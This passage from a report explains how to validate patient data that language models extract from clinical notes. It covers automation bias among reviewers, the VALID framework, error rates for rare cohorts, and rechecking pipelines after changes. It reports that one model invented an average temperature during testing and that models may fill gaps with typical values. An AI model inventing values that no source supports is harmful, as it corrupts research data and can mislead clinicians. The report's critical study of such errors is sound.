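An empty field has no quote to match, so the software has to search the note for a value the model might have missed. For the left eye's acuity, it could search for "left", "acuity", "VA", "20/" and "OS", the Latin abbreviation for the left eye. In the example note, this finds only the right eye's result. The judge can then read that passage and confirm that `null` is correct.

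If the search finds nothing, the software can accept the empty field without calling a model, so the check needs few model calls when most fields are empty. The search terms then have to include the abbreviations and spellings that local doctors use, because a value that the search misses never reaches the judge.

A search result only justifies a closer look, since a note can name a test without giving its result. VERGE excludes passages that deny a symptom, describe an old problem or mention the symptom without confirming it. Its search still produced objections to negative answers in 189 of the 367 flagged claims. Recall stayed at about 0.70, so these objections led to few lasting gains.

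A "denied" entry, unlike an empty one, needs a quote, such as "Denies smoking". The table should also record why each empty cell is empty. If the software removes a value because its quote failed a check, that cell needs a different code from a field the model left empty. Otherwise, a later user will mistake a disputed value for one the doctor never recorded.

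## Human review and the decision to use the data

Automated checks leave some values in dispute and miss some errors, so many teams have people review the output. However, a reviewer who sees a suggested value may accept it too readily. Some errors will remain after any review, and the team has to decide whether they are few enough for how it plans to use the data.

### Assisted chart review at Mount Sinai

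Inflammatory bowel disease can lead to bowel cancer, so the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York keep a research database of patients under surveillance. Junior doctors originally filled it in by reading charts. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, published in August 2026, tested whether clinicians could do this work better with a model's help.

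MedGemma ran on the hospital's own computers. For every value, the model returned a supporting quote and the number of the note containing it. A clinician could click the value to open the full note with the passage highlighted. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each annotated 20 patients, 10 by hand and 10 by correcting the model's output.

| | By hand | With the model |
|---|---|---|
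| Values that matched the gold standard | 142 of 207 (68.6%) | 185 of 207 (89.4%) |
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The gains were largest for facts scattered across several notes. The 38 patients had a median of 279 notes each, too many to read in 9.4 minutes, so the clinicians working by hand must have searched or skimmed. The researchers suggest that someone working this way may stop at the first plausible value.

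The sample was small. Each column covers 40 patient reviews by four people, with about five scored values per review because the team left out fields with fewer than four entries. Rare fields therefore have little effect on the results, although a false value does the most damage there. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy is 10 to 32 percentage points in the text but 7.5 to 31.5 in a figure caption. Both intervals are probably too narrow because values from the same patient or clinician are not independent.

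One clinician created the gold standard. When independent raters agreed on a value, the gold standard matched it 81% of the time, although the paper's discussion reports a match in every case where two manual annotators agreed. If 81% is right, some answers counted as errors were correct. This would explain a 21-point gap only if the gold standard's mistakes happened to favour the model.

MedGemma's own accuracy of 69.3% is an average over 12 fields, three of which scored zero because the model returned nothing. It averaged 92% on the other nine. The clinicians were therefore mostly confirming correct suggestions, and the interface gave them no way to see values the model had missed.

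Before any review, the model filled a field that the gold standard left empty in 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%). The 1,063 cases include fields that the gold standard filled, so the rate among empty fields is probably higher. The paper does not report how many of the 13 values the clinicians removed. It is good evidence that model assistance can improve a database overall, but it does not show how well reviewers catch unsupported values.

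### Whether reviewers reject wrong suggestions

People often rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Wrong suggestions from an AI system can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.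 Rating a mammogram takes more judgement than comparing an extracted acuity with a highlighted sentence, so reviewers of extracted data may do better.

Supporting quotes may make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first but the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

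The numbers are small, and physicians who already believed the answer may have read the sources generously. But misattributed evidence creates a similar situation for an extraction reviewer, who sees a real passage beside a wrong value. Having reviewers record their own answer first may not be enough either, since these physicians had done so.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate among pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments with correct advice, so the rate among those with wrong advice must be higher.

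Reviewing suggestions does not always save time. In a randomised trial described by Parikh, Kolla and Beothy, research staff checked patients' records against the entry criteria of cancer trials. Assistance improved accuracy modestly, but the average time per chart hardly differed (37.4 and 37.8 minutes), and automation bias limited performance in some areas. The Mount Sinai clinicians may have saved more time because they could go straight to a highlighted passage. Clinicians interviewed for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) also valued being able to jump to the source of an extraction. However, they preferred informal spot checks to labelling a test set. Spot checks can improve a prompt, but they do not provide an error rate.

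Model output that people have reviewed is also a poor gold standard for evaluating the same model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, and some of the workers saw a model's suggestions. Those workers were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against these labels, its F1 on some categories was up to 0.56 higher than against labels made without suggestions.

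A team can plant wrong values in the review queue to measure how many its reviewers accept, then remove all the planted values before releasing the data. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports that cancer specialists found 47.8% of the errors planted in simulated discharge summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%. Some planted values should have a genuine but irrelevant quote attached, because those are probably the hardest to reject.

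### Vital signs in the Taiwanese nursing system

Three hospitals of Taipei Medical University decided that human review was not enough for vital signs. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the notes that nurses hand to the next shift. Nurses confirmed every draft, but the developers stopped using the model to structure vital signs because it had invented an average temperature in testing.

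The nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, so they were not simply approving them. But the researchers did not record why the nurses made each edit, which could have corrected an error or just changed the wording to one the nurse preferred. Oddly, the logs for one hospital show the same number of edited drafts in October as in November for each of the three shifts. In every row of the timing table, the model's generation time is also about 15% of the nurses' review time. One was probably calculated from the other, so the table is weak evidence of how long nurses spent checking.

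The developers could stop using the model for temperatures because the nursing software already stored them as structured data and could display them directly. Before extracting any number from a note, a team should check whether the hospital already stores it in a table. The developers kept the model for summarising radiology and examination reports, where they found it more reliable.

### The VALID framework

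Checking values one at a time cannot show whether a whole dataset will give the right answer to a research question. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, propose a framework called VALID, which tests a dataset in three ways:

1. Trained people extract the same fields from a test set, and the team compares the model's accuracy with theirs, field by field.
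2. Software searches the full dataset for contradictory or implausible values.
3. Researchers repeat an analysis on the extracted data and compare the result with a human-abstracted dataset or an outside source.

*Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (Cohen, 2025) explains why high accuracy on individual fields is not enough. A date that is wrong by a few days can put a patient's treatments in the wrong order. Accuracy can be good on average but poor for one drug, and small errors in several fields can add up to a biased result. Checks for errors like these predate language models. *A Scalable Quality Assurance Process for Curating Oncology Electronic Health Records* (Lavery, Lepisto and colleagues, 2022) describes checking cancer data with automated queries, comparison with source data and double curation.

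Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer...*, applied VALID to 373,524 US patients. The model's F1 was 2.10% below the human abstractors' for the initial diagnosis and its date, and 2.11% below for the diagnosis of metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). In patients whose metastatic cancer no longer responded to hormone treatment, median survival with one class of drug was 25.3 months in the model-extracted data and 24.4 months in the human-abstracted data. With a second class, it was 15.8 and 15.9 months.

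In a newer application to 13,901 British patients, Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues (2026) made a more independent comparison by checking their results against the national cancer registry (*Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model...*).

| | Extracted data | National registry |
|---|---|---|
| One-year survival, stage III | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| One-year survival, stage IV | 85.4% | 84.3% |
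| Metastatic at diagnosis, 2021 | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| Prostate surgically removed, 2021 | 15.6% | 14.6% |

As a consistency check, they looked for prostate removal in patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis, for whom the operation is unusual. They found it in 0.3% of these patients, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer had spread later.

These results are encouraging, but all three teams work for Flatiron Health, which supplies such datasets to researchers and has a commercial interest in the datasets' reputation. Flatiron Health (2026) also describes itself as an independent affiliate of the drug company Roche. Neither prostate-cancer abstract states how large a difference would have counted as a failure. The share of metastatic cases was 2.2 percentage points higher in the extracted data than in the registry, a relative increase of 13%. That difference may be harmless in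 a survival study but serious in a study of how often doctors diagnose the disease late.

Replication can also miss hallucinated values. If a model fills gaps with typical values, the dataset will look more like the published literature and may reproduce known results very well. Consistency checks can miss these values too, because a typical value is rarely implausible. Only comparing the extracted data with the notes can expose them, and an F1 score alone doesn't separate them from other errors.

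### Why a rare cohort needs a very low error rate

Suppose 1% of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a rare disease. A model finds 95% of the patients who have it and wrongly selects 1% of those who do not.

- Patients with the disease: 100, of whom the model selects 95
- Patients without it: 9,900, of whom the model selects 99
- Total selected: 194

More than half of the selected patients (99 of 194, or 51%) do not have the disease, even though the model was right about 99% of all patients. If 50% of the patients with the disease develop a complication but only 10% of those without it do, a study of this cohort would report a rate of about 30% instead of 50%.

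The same model works well for a common disease. The table shows the false-positive rate needed to limit wrongly selected patients to 10% of the selection, assuming 95% recall.

| Patients with the disease | Rightly selected | Wrongly selected | Share of selection that is wrong | False-positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 70 | 2.4% | 4.5% |

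The last column comes from

maximum false-positive rate = recall × prevalence × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − prevalence))

By the rule of three, proving that a model meets the 0.11% limit would require testing it on about 2,800 patients without the disease and finding no false positives. Reviewing the 194 selected patients is much less work. At the Mount Sinai study's rate of 3.6 minutes per patient, it would take less than 12 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 charts by hand at 9.4 minutes each would take more than 1,500 hours.

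If the reviewers wrongly accept a fifth of the false positives, about 20 of the 115 patients left in the cohort (17%) will still be false positives. Review also will not recover the five patients the model missed. A random sample of 500 rejected charts would contain only 0.25 of these patients on average, so a team should look for them among rejected patients with a related drug, test or billing code.

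### Choosing acceptable rates and fields to review

A single accuracy threshold cannot suit every use, because the consequences of an error depend on how the data are used. The rules in this table are starting points, not published standards.

| Use | Most harmful error | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates for a trial | Missing an eligible patient | Set a minimum recall and have staff review everyone selected |
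| Studying a rare disease | Including the wrong patients | Review every selected patient |
| Estimating how common a finding is | More errors in one direction than the other | Correct the estimate with measured error rates and report its uncertainty |
| Studying survival or treatment | Wrong dates or an impossible order of events | Limit the share of dates outside a set tolerance and review every contradiction |
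| Showing data to the treating clinician | Any wrong dose or measurement | Display the original data or have someone confirm each value against the note |

The team should set its limits before it sees the test results and compare them with the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. If the limit is 2% and the estimate is 1% with an interval from 0.3% to 3%, the model has not yet passed. Sample size matters here. Schwethelm and colleagues got their 171 cases per section from a standard formula:

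cases needed = 1.96² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / margin²

A margin of error of 6 percentage points is useful when accuracy is around 80%, but it is far too wide to tell whether an invention rate is 1% or 3%. The test should also report results for important groups of patients, as Estevez and colleagues recommend, because an acceptable average can hide one clinic whose template causes many errors.

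Reviewing every field is rarely practical. The best candidates for full review are the fields that determine who enters the study and those that record its main outcome. Rare positive findings come next, along with any value that failed an automated check or on which two verifiers disagreed. For a common field with a low measured error rate, a random sample may be enough. The sample should include empty cells as well as filled ones so that reviewers can find omissions.

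When careful readers disagree on a field, it needs a clearer definition before more review. The *CONTEXT-PCa* protocol calls for reporting the causes of disagreement separately for each field. If most disagreements come from ambiguous notes, the team may have to merge categories, add "unclear" as an answer or drop the field.

### Rechecking after a change

An error rate applies to one combination of model, prompt, schema and type of note. Changing any of them can introduce new errors, even if the change improves the average. In their review of clinical extraction, Chen and colleagues recommend fixing the version of every component and recording it with each run, together with the settings, the results of automated checks and any human edits. Before a new version goes into use, the team should:

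1. Run the old and new versions on the same retained set of labelled notes.
2. Compare them cell by cell, since a version that corrects 12 values and breaks 9 others will seem only slightly better overall.
3. Run the unchanged old version twice as well, to learn how many cells differ by chance.
4. Use the new version on a small share of incoming notes for a trial period, with extra review.
5. Keep the old version available so that the team can return to it.

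If the team keeps adjusting the prompt until it does well on the retained notes, the score on those notes will be too favourable. A final test needs notes that nobody used for development. Schwethelm and colleagues did their final validation only after freezing the extraction pipeline.

A new hospital, a redesigned note template or a new laboratory test also calls for a fresh sample, even if the software is the same. Between planned checks, a sudden rise in empty fields, parse failures or reviewers' corrections is a good reason for an extra check.

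Mixing results from different model versions in one table can create a false trend. Suppose the model from the rare-disease example processes one year's patients, and a new version with a false-positive rate of 2% processes the next year's. Each year has 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The table will show 194 cases in the first year and 293 in the second, an apparent rise of 51%. Running the new version on both years' notes makes the two counts comparable, though both will still be too high. If that costs too much, the team can run both versions on a sample from each year and estimate how much of the rise comes from the change in version.
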